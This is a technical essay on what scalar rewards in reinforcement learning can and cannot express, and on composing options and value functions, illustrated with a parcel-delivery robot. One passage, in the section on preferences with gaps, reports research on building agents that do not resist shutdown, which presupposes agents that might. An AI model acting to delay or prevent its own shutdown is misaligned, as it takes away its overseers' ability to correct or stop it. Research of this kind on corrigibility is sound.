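A scalar reward cannot express a threshold either, for a similar reason. A 5% cap on the chance of breakage allows the robot to take the short route on up to half its runs, so an owner who wants as many short trips as the cap permits wants it to take that route exactly half the time. Setting c = 0.9 makes the two routes equally good, but then every mixture of them is equally good, including always taking the short route, which exceeds the cap. Skalse and Abate point out that learning algorithms exist for strict priorities and for constraints, so an agent can learn these tasks even though no single Markov reward ranks its policies correctly.

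### Risk

Many people prefer a certain payoff of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually describe this with a utility function that flattens as the total grows, such as the square root. A designer can do the same when the agent receives a single reward at the end, by giving rewards of √5 and √11 instead of 5 and 11.

It stops working when payments add up over many steps. If an agent's utility is the square root of its total, its attitude to the same gamble depends on how much it has already collected:

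| Already collected | Utility of a sure 5 | Expected utility of a 50% chance of 11 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | ½√11 ≈ 1.66 | the sure 5 |
| 100 | √105 ≈ 10.25 | ½√100 + ½√111 ≈ 10.27 | the gamble |

A Markov reward doesn't depend on the amount already collected, so it can't make an agent prefer the sure payment in one case and the gamble in the other. Skalse and Abate prove a general version. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable infinite histories in the same order, one return is a rescaled version of the other, possibly with a constant added. The designer therefore can't choose rewards that make the new return a nonlinear function of the original. The theorem covers even histories that a particular environment rules out. In an environment that branches like a tree and gives rewards only at the ends of the branches, any such function is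 possible, but the designer has to know the tree, and the reward may produce different behaviour elsewhere.

Adding the running total to the state solves this too, but if the total can be any whole number from 0 to 100, there are 101 times as many states. The agent also has to keep receiving rewards after training so that it can track the total, whereas an ordinary trained policy doesn't need them. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) describes this requirement for agents with several objectives. Needing rewards after training could be a serious burden for a robot whose rewards come from a human rater or an expensive sensor.

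Some attitudes to risk cannot be expressed as a scalar reward, however much the agent remembers. In the economist Maurice Allais's paradox, many people choose a certain prize over a slightly risky larger one, then reverse their choice when the chance of winning each prize is cut by the same proportion. The reversal violates the independence axiom, which preferences must satisfy for a scalar reward to represent them. This is an objection to reward only if one sees the reversal as a reasonable wish for certainty rather than a mistake.

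### Being able to return

A task can concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to go back, but it must not enter a state from which it couldn't return.

A designer who wants a robot to avoid getting trapped can penalise it for entering a cellar whose door locks behind it, but in a house where the cellar has a second exit, the same penalty forbids something harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that any modal task, meaning one stated in terms of what is possible, has an ordinary reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible. Abel and colleagues found a related limit, that some tasks have a reward in each of several environments but no reward that works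 in all of them.

A designer who knows the house can therefore express the task, but only by listing every state from which the robot couldn't return. Skalse and Abate think this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in environments nobody has mapped. The list also makes the reward brittle. They suggest that a robot trained in an imperfect simulation would be safer if it avoided states from which it could quickly get into danger, rather than only the dangerous states, because the simulation may understate the risk.

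They also sketch a way for the agent to do the listing itself. While it learns the main task, it learns a second value function for getting back to the start, and it scales its reward for each step by how well it could return from the state it has reached. They haven't tested the method, but they expect it to work with standard learning algorithms. The designer would write the instruction once, and the agent would fill in the details for each house. The reward would then depend on the agent's own estimates of what it can do.

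### Several rewards with limits, and other languages

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) asks how much a designer gains by using several Markov rewards and accepting every policy whose expected total for each reward reaches a lower limit. Miura's main example is the corridor problem with different labels. If the robot gets one point for keeping right in A and one for keeping left in B, the discounted totals are 4.74 for LL, 5.26 for RR, 0 for LR and 10 for RL. Requiring a total between 2 and 8 therefore selects the two acceptable policies, LL and RR. This range can be written as two rewards, the points and their negative, with lower limits of 2 and −8.

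Miura proves that this always works when every policy takes a fixed action in each state, provided that no acceptable policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as an unacceptable one. The designer may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. The method can fail when policies are random. A robot that tosses a coin in every corridor collects 5 points on average and meets both limits, although nobody could predict which side it will take. Its average behaviour lies exactly halfway between LL and RR, so any limits on expected totals that accept those two also accept it. Rewarding the robot for remembering its side avoids this problem.

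Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways to state a goal, using the test of ranking all policies. They checked every pair to see whether one could express everything the other could. Each of the following has a blind spot:

| How the designer states the goal | What it cannot express |
|---|---|
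| A reward machine | A ranking in which a tiny change of policy makes a sudden difference |
| A logical formula that is true or false of each run | A strict ranking of three fixed policies when nothing is left to chance |
| The average reward over an endless run | Any preference about how the run begins |
| Any score for a whole run, averaged over runs | Reaching a 50% chance of an event, with no credit for going higher |
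| Any score for a whole policy | Some strict priorities |

The first row covers goals such as "leave the house eventually". A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step is certain to leave eventually, and a robot with no chance never will, but their expected discounted rewards are almost the same.

The most expressive languages on the list are probably impractical. One requires a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 1,600 rewards for a task with 20 states and 4 actions. Another encodes the whole history in the digits of a single number, which a computer can't do because its precision is finite. Subramani and colleagues didn't study how hard it is to optimise for objectives written in each language. They also considered only policies that ignore the past, which puts languages with memory at a disadvantage.

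They acknowledge that anyone who accepts the continuity and independence axioms may have little reason to look for a more powerful language, which casts doubt on their own project. When only finitely many runs are possible, a ranking that depends only on the probabilities of those runs, and that no averaged score for whole runs can express, must violate at least one of these axioms. Keeping to one side and being cautious with a running total satisfy the classical axioms and need only memory. Strict priorities, fair odds and caps on probability need a language that can express rankings that violate an axiom, so the case for such a language depends on whether people are entitled to those goals.

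### Preferences with gaps

All these tests assume that the designer can compare any two outcomes, or will accept the reward's ranking where they can't. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues question that assumption, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that seem to have no common measure. In Chang's example, a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be greater. Happiness and justice may also lack a common measure, as may a walk on the beach and a good breakfast, but a scalar reward still assigns each of them a number.

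The parcel robot's owner may know only that a broken vase matters between half as much and three times as much as a delivery. The short route is better at a penalty of c = 0.5, by 0.689 to 0.656, while the long route is better at c = 3, as before. An owner who prefers a route only when it is better at every penalty in the range therefore has no preference between them. Setting c to 0.9 makes the routes tie, but it doesn't capture this lack of preference, because the tie would break as soon as either route became slightly faster.

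The mathematician Robert Aumann, who considered completeness too strong an assumption about people, published a utility theory without it in 1962. His theory still has a utility function that gives the preferred option a higher expected value whenever a person has a preference. But one option can also have a higher expected value than another without being preferred. An agent that maximises such a function respects all of its owner's preferences but also acts on preferences the owner doesn't have.

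The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using gaps in an agent's preferences to build agents that don't resist being switched off. The agent would have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths. It would then have no reason to give anything up to delay or cause its shutdown. Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds with a reward that shrinks each time the agent repeats a run length it has recently chosen. The agents learned to vary the length at random while still doing the task well. That reward isn't Markov, because it depends on earlier episodes. A Markov reward wouldn't work, because none makes a random choice the only best one.

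Philosophers object that an agent with gaps in its preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Somebody with no preference between a career in music and one in medicine might swap music for medicine, then swap medicine for a music career with a lower salary. Each swap seems permissible, but the person ends up with something they like less than what they started with. One remedy is to refuse any option that is worse than one already given up. The agent then has to remember what it has given up, so the state must include part of its past, as in the corridors.

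## Whether reward maximisation blocks composition, modularity and interpretation

Even when a reward expresses a goal correctly, maximising it may be a poor way to plan. Ringstrom and Schrater illustrate this with a honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend across a mountain range. The badger needs a key to open the door in the pass, and it must drink often enough to stay alive. Its position, water level and list of collected items are separate systems, connected by its actions.

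Ringstrom and Schrater argue that a value function serves such an agent badly because it doesn't show which events the agent may cause, the values of sub-goals don't add up to the value of the whole task, and a change in one system can make the entire function out of date. Researchers who work with rewards have answers to all three objections, but most involve storing something besides a single value function.

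### Reading events from a value

The parcel robot's two routes have the same value, 0.6561, which doesn't show the risk of a breakage. Ringstrom and Schrater name one exception, in which the value function contains everything that their own method would record. If no outcome depends on chance and every step costs the same, the best policy takes the shortest path, and dividing the total cost by the cost per step gives the arrival time. An infinite cost means that the agent can't reach the goal.

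In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent stores the probability of each possible return as well as the average, as Lowet believes the brain does. At a penalty of 0.9, the short route returns 0.81 on nine runs in ten and −0.729 on the tenth, while the long route always returns 0.6561. These distributions distinguish the two routes, but the owner still has to work out what the −0.729 represents, because in a house with several fragile objects it might not be the vase.

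If the robot has a model of the house, its owner can recover the events in full. One takes the policy that maximises reward and treats delivery and breakage as states where the run ends. Let N be the matrix of probabilities of moving between ordinary states under that policy, and T the matrix of probabilities of moving from an ordinary state to an end state. The chance of starting in state i and ending in state j at step t is then entry (i, j) of

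Nᵗ⁻¹T.

For the short route, this gives a 0.9 chance of delivery and a 0.1 chance of breakage, both at step 2.

Ringstrom and Schrater describe this calculation themselves. They object that it takes two passes, one backwards to find the policy and one forwards to find out what the policy does, and that the value function contributes nothing to the second pass. This is a fair criticism of value functions as explanations, but a weak objection to maximising reward, because the robot in this example maximises reward and its owner can still find out how likely it is to break the vase.

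### Joining two tasks

Suppose that after the first delivery the robot has to take a second parcel to a neighbour, three steps further on, for another reward of 1. Starting from the first door, this task is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. Adding 0.729 to 0.6561 gives 1.385 for either route, which is too high for both. The second task starts late, and after a breakage it doesn't start at all. The correct values are

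short route: 0.6561 + 0.729 × 0.729 = 1.188

long route: 0.6561 + 0.6561 × 0.729 = 1.134

The first factor in each product is the probability of reaching the first door, discounted for the time it takes. This is 0.9 × 0.9² for the short route and 0.9⁴ for the long route. The two routes had equal values for the first delivery but are no longer equally good.

This supports Ringstrom and Schrater's claim about composition. They say there is no known way to solve a large task with only a few rewarded states by optimising a value function for each sub-goal and adding up the results. But the example also shows what is missing. Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, who introduced options in 1999, gave each option a model with two parts. One is R(s), the expected discounted reward until the option stops. The other is a discounted transition model,

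P(s′ | s) = Σ γᵏ × (probability that the option stops in s′ after k steps),

with the sum running over k. Two options in a row then have the model

R₁₂(s) = R₁(s) + Σ P₁(s′ | s) R₂(s′)

P₁₂(s″ | s) = Σ P₁(s′ | s) P₂(s″ | s′),

where both sums run over the states s′ in which the first option can stop. The result has the same form as the parts, so a planner can add a third option in the same way. Rewards therefore do compose exactly along a sequence, as long as each option comes with a record of where it ends.

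Ringstrom and Schrater place their work in this family of option models. Their main addition is to keep time separate from probability. A discounted transition of 0.729 can mean a 90% chance of arriving at step 2 or certain arrival at step 3. If the robot's battery lasts five steps, only arriving at step 2 leaves enough charge for the second delivery. The option kernel distinguishes the two cases because it lists end states and times separately. Ringstrom and Schrater also show how to calculate an option's ordinary value from its kernel, for any reward on its end states, so a robot that maximises reward could use the same kernel.

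### Good parts and bad wholes

Exact chaining doesn't guarantee a good plan. If the breakage penalty rises to 1, the long route becomes slightly better for the first delivery alone, at 0.656 against 0.648. With the second delivery included, the short route is better, at 1.179 against 1.134. A robot that optimises each delivery in turn therefore ends up with the worse plan.

Dropping the reward wouldn't solve this. Suppose the robot has the five-step battery and maximises its chance of success on each delivery. It takes the long route because that never fails, arrives at step 4 and doesn't have enough battery left for the second delivery. If it had taken the short route, it would have completed both with probability 0.9. Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that their options can be too cautious, and they list how to choose better ones for plans with several goals as an open problem.

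Abel and Ho illustrate the general difficulty in *The syntax and semantics of goals* with a rat that wants a big piece of cheese. Under one goal, the rat should also collect a small blue piece, and under another, a small pink piece. Averaging the best paths for the two goals sends the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small pieces, whereas the best path for the joint goal collects all three. The rat has to combine the goals before it plans. An agent that stores finished behaviours and blends them later can make the same mistake, whatever it was maximising when it learned them.

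### Tasks that combine exactly

For some classes of task, a blend of old solutions is the best solution to the new task. Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, described such a class. The agent has a default behaviour, such as drifting at random, and pays for departing from it. With the right measure of departure, the Bellman equation becomes linear. If v(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, the equation holds for the "desirability" z(s) = e^(−v(s)):

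z(s) = e^(−q(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′)

Here q(s) is the cost of being in s, and p gives the probabilities of moving under the default behaviour. The equation contains no maximum, so solutions to different tasks can be added.

Suppose a robot that drifts from the hall ends up in the kitchen with probability 0.3, in the study with probability 0.2, and otherwise somewhere else. If only the final room matters, the hall's desirability is 0.3 for the task of reaching the kitchen and 0.2 for the task of reaching the study. For a task that accepts either room, it is the sum of the two, 0.5. The corresponding costs, 1.20, 1.61 and 0.69, don't add in this way. The best policy for the combined task mixes the two old policies, starting with 60% of the kitchen policy and 40% of the study policy.

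The method restricts how the agent can act. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, state the restriction as a requirement that noise and controls act in the same subspace, which means roughly that the agent can change its state only in ways that chance already could. The parcel robot doesn't meet this requirement, because once it is on the short route it can't do anything to make a breakage less likely. Where the requirement is met, the method extends to larger plans. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2017), in *Hierarchy through composition with multitask LMDPs*, used it to build a hierarchy that runs blends of learned tasks in parallel. Ringstrom and Schrater know of such results and object that they restrict the reward or cost too narrowly.

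*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) combines tasks using "and", "or" and "not". The tasks share states, actions and transitions in a deterministic environment. Each task ends in one of several goal states, and the tasks differ only in which of these the agent should reach.

Ordinary value functions aren't enough to combine tasks with "and". Suppose one task accepts the kitchen or the study, another accepts the study or the bedroom, and the study is the farthest of the three. Each value function reflects only the nearest acceptable room, the kitchen for the first task and the bedroom for the second, so neither contains information about the study, the only room that satisfies both tasks.

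Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a separate value for every goal, with a heavy penalty for finishing at any goal other than the one it is pursuing. To combine two tasks with "or", it takes the larger of their values for each goal, and for "and" it takes the smaller. For "not", it adds the values for a task in which every goal is good to those for a task in which none is, then subtracts the values for the original task. In the example, let each step cost 0.1, an acceptable room pay 2 and any other room cost 0.1:

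| Task | Kitchen, 2 steps away | Study, 6 steps away | Bedroom, 3 steps away | Best room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen or study | 1.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 | kitchen |
| Study or bedroom | −0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | bedroom |
| Both conditions ("and") | −0.3 | 1.4 | −0.4 | study |
| Either condition ("or") | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | kitchen |
| Not "kitchen or study" | −0.3 | −0.7 | 1.7 | bedroom |

In a grid world with 40 goals, an agent designed by Nangue Tasse and colleagues had to learn 7 base tasks, while an earlier method that could only combine tasks with "or" needed 40. In a simple video game, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could collect blue squares without further training.

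Much of this power comes from assuming that nothing is random. Each column of the table contains only two different numbers, one for when the room is acceptable and one for when it isn't. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that this is always so. Two value functions are therefore enough for any number of goals, and the agent can combine tasks by combining their lists of acceptable goals and looking up the numbers.

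With random transitions, the columns are no longer independent. An action that leads to the kitchen or the study with equal probability is excellent if both are acceptable and risky if only one is. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in some environments every possible set of acceptable goals has a different best action. With 16 goals, there are 65,535 such sets. They also tested agents in a grid of 16 rooms, where the agents sometimes slipped. Composed policies came close to the best possible return when slips were rare, but fell further below it as the chance of slipping rose towards 50%.

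In this algebra, "and" means ending in a state that satisfies both conditions. It doesn't cover collecting two pieces of cheese, so the rat would need another method to pursue goals in sequence.

### Changing the reward

A value function over several connected systems needs an entry for every combination of their states. For a robot with 100 positions, 50 battery levels and five parcels, each either delivered or not, that makes 100 × 50 × 2⁵ = 160,000 entries. If the owner fits a battery that drains half as fast, any of these entries may change, even though the house and the parcels have not.

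Ringstrom and Schrater want a representation that lets the owner replace only the part for the battery. A robot that keeps separate models of the house, the battery and the parcels already has such a representation, whether or not it maximises a reward. Both this robot and Ringstrom and Schrater's agent have to plan again with the new battery, and Ringstrom and Schrater concede that their agent's search for a plan can take exponential time. Their criticism therefore applies to a robot that keeps only the 160,000 values.

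If only the reward changes, the robot may not need to plan again at all. In 1993 the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation, a table S in which the entry S(i, j) is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an agent that starts in state i and follows a fixed policy. Writing the rewards as a list r, with one for each state, and the policy's transition probabilities as a matrix P, the values are

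v = Sr, where S = I + γP + γ²P² + …

With the successor representation, a new reward needs only a new multiplication. Ringstrom and Schrater still consider the representation a poor basis for planning. It counts visits to every state along the way, whereas a planner mostly needs to know where and when an option ends. Its discount mixes probability with time, as in the option models. Two successor representations can't be joined into one for a sequence of policies, because neither records where the first policy stops. A successor representation also can't be broken down into smaller ones for the position, the battery and the parcels. These criticisms are sound, but they concern joining tasks and handling several systems, not changing the reward.

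Successor features make the method more compact by replacing the states with a few features that matter for the reward. For the parcel robot, two are enough:

| | Discounted deliveries | Discounted breakages | Value at c = 0.5 | Value at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.689 | 0.486 |
| Long route | 0.6561 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.656 |

If the owner buys a more expensive vase and raises c from 0.5 to 3, the robot multiplies the stored features by the new weights and switches to the long route without solving the Bellman equation again. In each state, it chooses the action with the highest value under any stored policy, which is called generalised policy improvement. If the features are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, but it may not be the best one for the new reward. The method requires the reward to be a weighted sum of the features,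 and the robot has to learn the features again if the house changes.

Another limitation, as Murphy points out, is that the weights stay fixed throughout the task. A robot may need to avoid its charger while its battery is full and go there when the battery runs low. *The Option Keyboard* (2021) addresses this by letting the weights depend on the state, so the agent can change its mixture of behaviours during the task.

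### Mixing rewards at scale

Newer work tries similar ideas in much larger environments. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), a controller chooses one of several reward functions, and a lower-level policy pursues it for a while. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, let the controller mix the reward functions instead. They start from a theorem that divides an agent's losses into two parts. The first is what the agent loses while learning which option to use. The second is the gap between the best possible policy and the best plan that the available options allow, multiplied by the number of steps. Mixing reward functions makes more behaviours available, which reduces the gap.

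They tested this on NetHack, a computer game about exploring a dungeon with many levels. The controller could mix rewards for exploring new areas, climbing back up a level, wearing better armour, eating and gaining experience. Over 40 billion steps, the mixing agent started more slowly than its rivals but overtook them after about 5 billion and finished with a higher return. It found a side branch of the dungeon, which the player enters by going back up, about twice as often as the next best agent. Adding reward functions generally helped the mixing agent, but it made the agent that chose one at a time worse.

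Matthews and colleagues think mixing helps mainly because the agent explores more. Better long-term planning doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because the controller's performance hardly changed when they varied how far ahead it looked.

Ringstrom and Schrater say that no known decomposition of value functions solves a perfectly specified problem on the scale of the video game *The Legend of Zelda*. The NetHack result shows that an agent can reuse and combine rewards in a large game, but it doesn't refute their claim, because it gives no rule for calculating the value of a mixture of rewards from the values of its parts. Without such a rule, the network had to learn how to behave under each mixture.

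### Separate rewards for separate needs

An agent can also learn from several separate rewards and combine what it has learned only when it chooses an action. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared this design with a single-reward design in a grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Each agent had to keep four steadily falling internal levels, such as water and sugar, close to a target of 5. One agent learned from a single reward for reducing its overall deviation from the targets. The other had four modules, each with a reward for one level, and took the action with the highest total value across the modules. Both had about 1.09 million trainable parameters.

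The single agent did better when it began with a long period of random actions. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single agents with almost no random exploration, perhaps because a module that loses the vote ends up in places it wouldn't have chosen. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value neither agent had seen. The modular agent kept the other three levels stable, while the single agent lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

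Part of that failure may come from the formula used to combine the rewards, rather than from combining them. The formula takes the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers. When all the other levels are on target, correcting a deviation of 1 earns a reward of 1. Once one level is stuck at 20, its deviation of 15 dominates the sum, and the same correction earns √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. In the modular agent, a stuck level doesn't change the rewards for the others. A single agent rewarded with the plain sum of the four separate rewards would have been a fairer comparison.

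A journal article on the same design, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents also coped better as the number of needs grew. Both studies support modularity, but every module in them maximises a reward. Adding the modules' values is only an approximation, because each module's values are calculated as if that module will control all later actions, so the rat's problem can return when two needs call for different actions.

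### Recovering the world from values

A value function doesn't contain a model of the world, but value functions for enough different rewards do. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, proved this in June 2026. Ordinarily, an agent uses the Bellman equation to find values when it knows the transition probabilities. They turn the equation round. For a state s, an action a and a goal g, it reads

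Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g),

where Q is the value of taking the action and M(s′, g) is the reward for arriving in s′ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. If Q and M are known, each goal gives one linear equation for the unknown probabilities P. With enough independent equations, there is only one solution.

The tie between the parcel robot's routes shows why the values for one goal may not be enough to work out where each action leads. One step into either route, the robot's position is worth 0.729, so a first action worth 0.6561 could lead to either position. If we add a second reward of 1 for a broken vase and 0 for everything else, and keep the robot's behaviour the same, setting out on the short route is worth 0.081 under this reward and setting out on the long route is worth 0. We can then tell from the two sets of values together which action leads where.

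If nothing in the environment is random, a single goal is enough to identify the transitions for almost every choice of rewards. Simple rewards are often exceptions. For example, if the agent is rewarded only for reaching one place, any two places at the same distance from it have the same value. With random transitions, the general guarantee needs at least as many goals as states. Letcher and colleagues also show that in some of these random environments no single reward identifies the transitions, even with the values of every policy at every discount factor.

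Their method for extracting the model, P-learning, adjusts a guess at the transition probabilities until it agrees with the agent's values. They tried it on a simulated two-jointed arm trained to reach only four positions. The arm's learned values were quite inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. They then trained new policies entirely inside that model, and these did nearly as well as possible on three goals that weren't used in training. The training goals were all positions, but one of the new goals was to reach a particular velocity, which successor features based on position couldn't have expressed.

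Ringstrom and Schrater accept that maximising reward could in principle produce structures like theirs, but they aren't convinced that current neural networks will learn them. The arm experiment gives some reason for optimism, since an accurate model emerged without anyone training the agent to build one. But the model is a single table or network for the whole environment, without separate parts for a battery and a house. Letcher and colleagues also haven't tested P-learning on very large finite environments, and extracting a model doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

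Ringstrom and Schrater are therefore right that a single value function hides events, can't be added to another to solve a longer task, and may need recomputing when one system changes. But the criticisms about interpretation and modularity fail against reward itself, because an agent can maximise reward and keep a model in separate parts. The criticism about composition is harder to dismiss, because option models join tasks exactly but don't show which options to build, and the rules for directly combining optimal solutions apply only to restricted classes of task. However, the five-step battery causes the same problem for an agent that maximises its chance of success, so giving up reward doesn't by itself solve it.

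## Planning for goals and constraints without a reward function

Ringstrom and Schrater's Task MDP keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP but replaces the reward with two functions. The goal function f_g(x, a) is the probability that taking action a in state x achieves the goal. The constraint function f_c(x, a) is the probability that taking the action in that state violates no constraint.

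At each step, one of three things happens:

- success, with probability f₁ = f_g f_c
- neither success nor a violation, so that the agent carries on, with probability f₂ = (1 − f_g) f_c
- a violation, with probability 1 − f_c

Suppose the parcel robot holds out a parcel at somebody's door. The person takes it with probability 0.8, and the robot's arm has an independent 5% chance of knocking over a vase. Then f_g is 0.8 and f_c is 0.95, which gives a 76% chance of success, a 19% chance of having to try again and a 5% chance of a violation, since breaking the vase counts as a violation even if the person takes the parcel.

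The agent looks for the policy with the highest feasibility, meaning the probability of reaching the goal without first violating a constraint. Feasibility, κ, satisfies

κ(x) = maxₐ [ f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′) ],

with the sum running over the possible next states. In words, the agent either succeeds now, or gets through this step safely and succeeds later. If the robot at the door can keep trying, κ = 0.76 + 0.19κ, so its feasibility is 0.76/0.81, or about 0.94. Control engineers had already used equations of this kind to calculate how likely a system is to reach a target safely.

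κ is 1 at the robot's delivery point and 0 where the vase breaks. It is 0.9 one step before the end of the short route and 1 everywhere on the long route. At the start, the robot compares 0.9 with 1 and takes the long route.

Because the equation has no discount factor, it doesn't favour reaching the goal sooner. If the robot waits in the hall for a step, its feasibility is still 1, so a robot that only maximised feasibility could wait forever. Ringstrom and Schrater therefore add a second equation, which picks the action with the shortest expected time to success from among those with the highest feasibility. It never picks a faster action with lower feasibility. Setting off now takes four steps and waiting first takes five, so the robot sets off.

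The calculation also has to start from the right values. In a sealed room where nothing can happen, the first equation reduces to κ = κ, which any number satisfies. Ringstrom and Schrater's algorithm, feasibility iteration, starts with κ at 0 everywhere and applies the equation repeatedly, so a state's feasibility rises only if the agent can get from there to the goal. The ordinary Bellman equation with γ below 1 has a single solution, so it doesn't need this precaution.

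### The option kernel

While it works out the policy, feasibility iteration also fills in two tables. The success table η⁺(x_f, t | x) gives the probability that an agent starting in x first reaches the goal in state x_f after t steps. It follows the rule

η⁺(x_f, t | x) = f₂(x, a) Σ P(x′ | x, a) η⁺(x_f, t − 1 | x′),

where a is the policy's action in x. The entry for succeeding on the spot, at t = 0, is f₁(x, a). The failure table η⁻ follows the same rule, but its entry for t = 0 is the probability of a violation, 1 − f_c(x, a).

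The exception is a state where κ(x) is 0. The agent has no chance of success there, so it stops at once and the table records a certain failure at t = 0. This keeps a robot that has locked itself out from wandering indefinitely. Ringstrom and Schrater prove that with this rule every run eventually ends in success or failure, so the probabilities in the two tables add up to 1. Adding the tables gives the option kernel, which for the short route contains a 0.9 chance of delivery and a 0.1 chance of breakage, both at step 2. The two equations that choose the policy and the two that fill in the tables are the Option Kernel Bellman Equations.

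The kernel of one option followed by another is

η₁₂(x″, t | x) = Σ η₂(x″, t − t₁ | x′) η₁(x′, t₁ | x),

where the sum runs over every state x′ and time t₁ at which the first option can end. The rule multiplies probabilities and adds times.

Suppose that after delivering the first parcel, the robot takes a second one to the neighbour. This trip takes three steps and succeeds with probability 0.8, because the neighbour's gate is sometimes locked.

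| | Short route, then neighbour | Long route, then neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Both parcels delivered | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, at step 5 | 0.8, at step 7 |
| Vase broken on the first leg | 0.1, at step 2 | never |
| Gate locked on the second leg | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, at step 5 | 0.2, at step 7 |

The breakage stays at step 2 because of the rule about hopeless states. Once the vase is broken, the second option can't succeed, so it ends immediately and adds no time. An owner who needs both parcels delivered by step 6 can see that the first plan has a 72% chance of meeting that deadline and the second has none.

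The result is another option kernel, so the robot can treat "deliver both parcels" as a single action in a longer plan. If nothing else in the task depends on time, it can add up the entries for each end state and store only the totals, which are 0.72 for success and 0.28 for failure.

In reward-based planning, Silver and Ciosek's *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models* (2012) had already built option models out of other option models in this way, for any sub-goal as well as for the overall aim of maximising reward. The standard option model, which *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* uses, accounts for time only through the discount, so with γ at 0.9 it would record the 0.72 at step 5 as the single number 0.425.

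### Several systems at once

Besides its position, the parcel robot has a battery and a checklist of parcels, which it can affect only by acting somewhere in the house. Ringstrom and Schrater describe these links with an affordance function, F(α | x, a), which is the probability that taking action a in place x causes the change α in another system. For example, plugging in at the charger charges the battery, and picking up a parcel ticks an item on the checklist. Nearly all the robot's other actions have the same default effect of draining the battery slightly and leaving the checklist unchanged. A second function works in the opposite direction, so that an item on the checklist, such as a key, can open a door in the house.

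The robot from the previous section, with 100 positions, 50 battery levels and five parcels, has 160,000 combined states. An option kernel over all of them would need a table of 160,000 × 160,000, or about 26 billion, entries for every possible duration. Ringstrom and Schrater's factorisation theorem gives conditions under which the agent can keep separate tables for the separate systems:

η(x_f, z_f, t | x, z) = η(x_f, t | x) × ρ₁(z₁,f | z₁, t) × ρ₂(z₂,f | z₂, t) × …

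Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the states of the other systems, such as the battery. Each ρ gives the probability that a system moves from one state to another in t steps if only the default effect acts on it. The separate tables for this robot have 100² + 50² + 5 × 2² = 12,520 entries for each duration t.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the goal and constraint functions must be separable, meaning each system contributes its own factor and a violation in any one system is a violation overall. Second, whether the robot achieves the option's goal must depend only on its position and action. Third, until the option ends, every action the robot might take must have the same effect on the other systems.

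The last condition matters most. If every step drains the battery by one unit, a robot that arrives after four steps has used four units, so its battery level depends on how long the trip took but not on the path. If the robot might climb a steep ramp that drains the battery twice as fast, the time alone no longer determines the charge.

The formula above also assumes that nothing happens in the other systems before the robot arrives. To cover cases where the battery might run flat on the way, the full theorem adds a term for the first event in any system. The chance that no event has occurred by step t is the product of each system's chance of having had none, and the drop in this product from step t − 1 to step t is the chance that the first event occurs at step t. The agent therefore needs no joint calculation over all 160,000 states to rule out a trip that would outlast its battery.

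Ringstrom and Schrater handle places like the ramp by dividing the world into regions that each have a single default effect, and treating anything with a different effect as off limits for the current option. In one of their gridworlds, an agent warms up in a hot region and cools down in a cold one. It would overheat if it went straight to its goal, so it goes to the cold region first, then re-enters the hot region closer to the goal before it freezes. The plan uses three consecutive options. They suspect that a smaller set of options than theirs would be enough for problems like this, but leave the question to future research.

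### Searching for a plan

The agent computes one option for reaching each place where it can change something in another system. Each option must avoid the other such places, so the robot doesn't pick up the wrong parcel on its way to the right one. The agent then searches forwards from its current state, using the kernels to predict where each option would leave it, when, and with how much charge. It discards any option that can't succeed and repeats the process from each predicted state, which produces a tree of possible plans.

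If nothing is random, a search with an option for every state is guaranteed to find an optimal plan when one exists, because these options can reproduce any sequence of single actions. If the other systems also never change by themselves, the agent needs only the options that lead to places where it can change something. A checklist meets this second condition, but a battery doesn't because it changes by itself.

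The options can also serve new tasks. Ringstrom and Schrater split the affordance function into two tables. One lists the features of each place, such as a lake at a certain spot, and the other lists what each feature does, such as a lake allowing drinking. If the owner of the parcel robot puts medicine where the parcels used to be, the robot updates the two tables and can use the same options to work through a new checklist. If the owner fits a new battery, the robot replaces the battery's ρ and keeps the rest, but it still has to search again.

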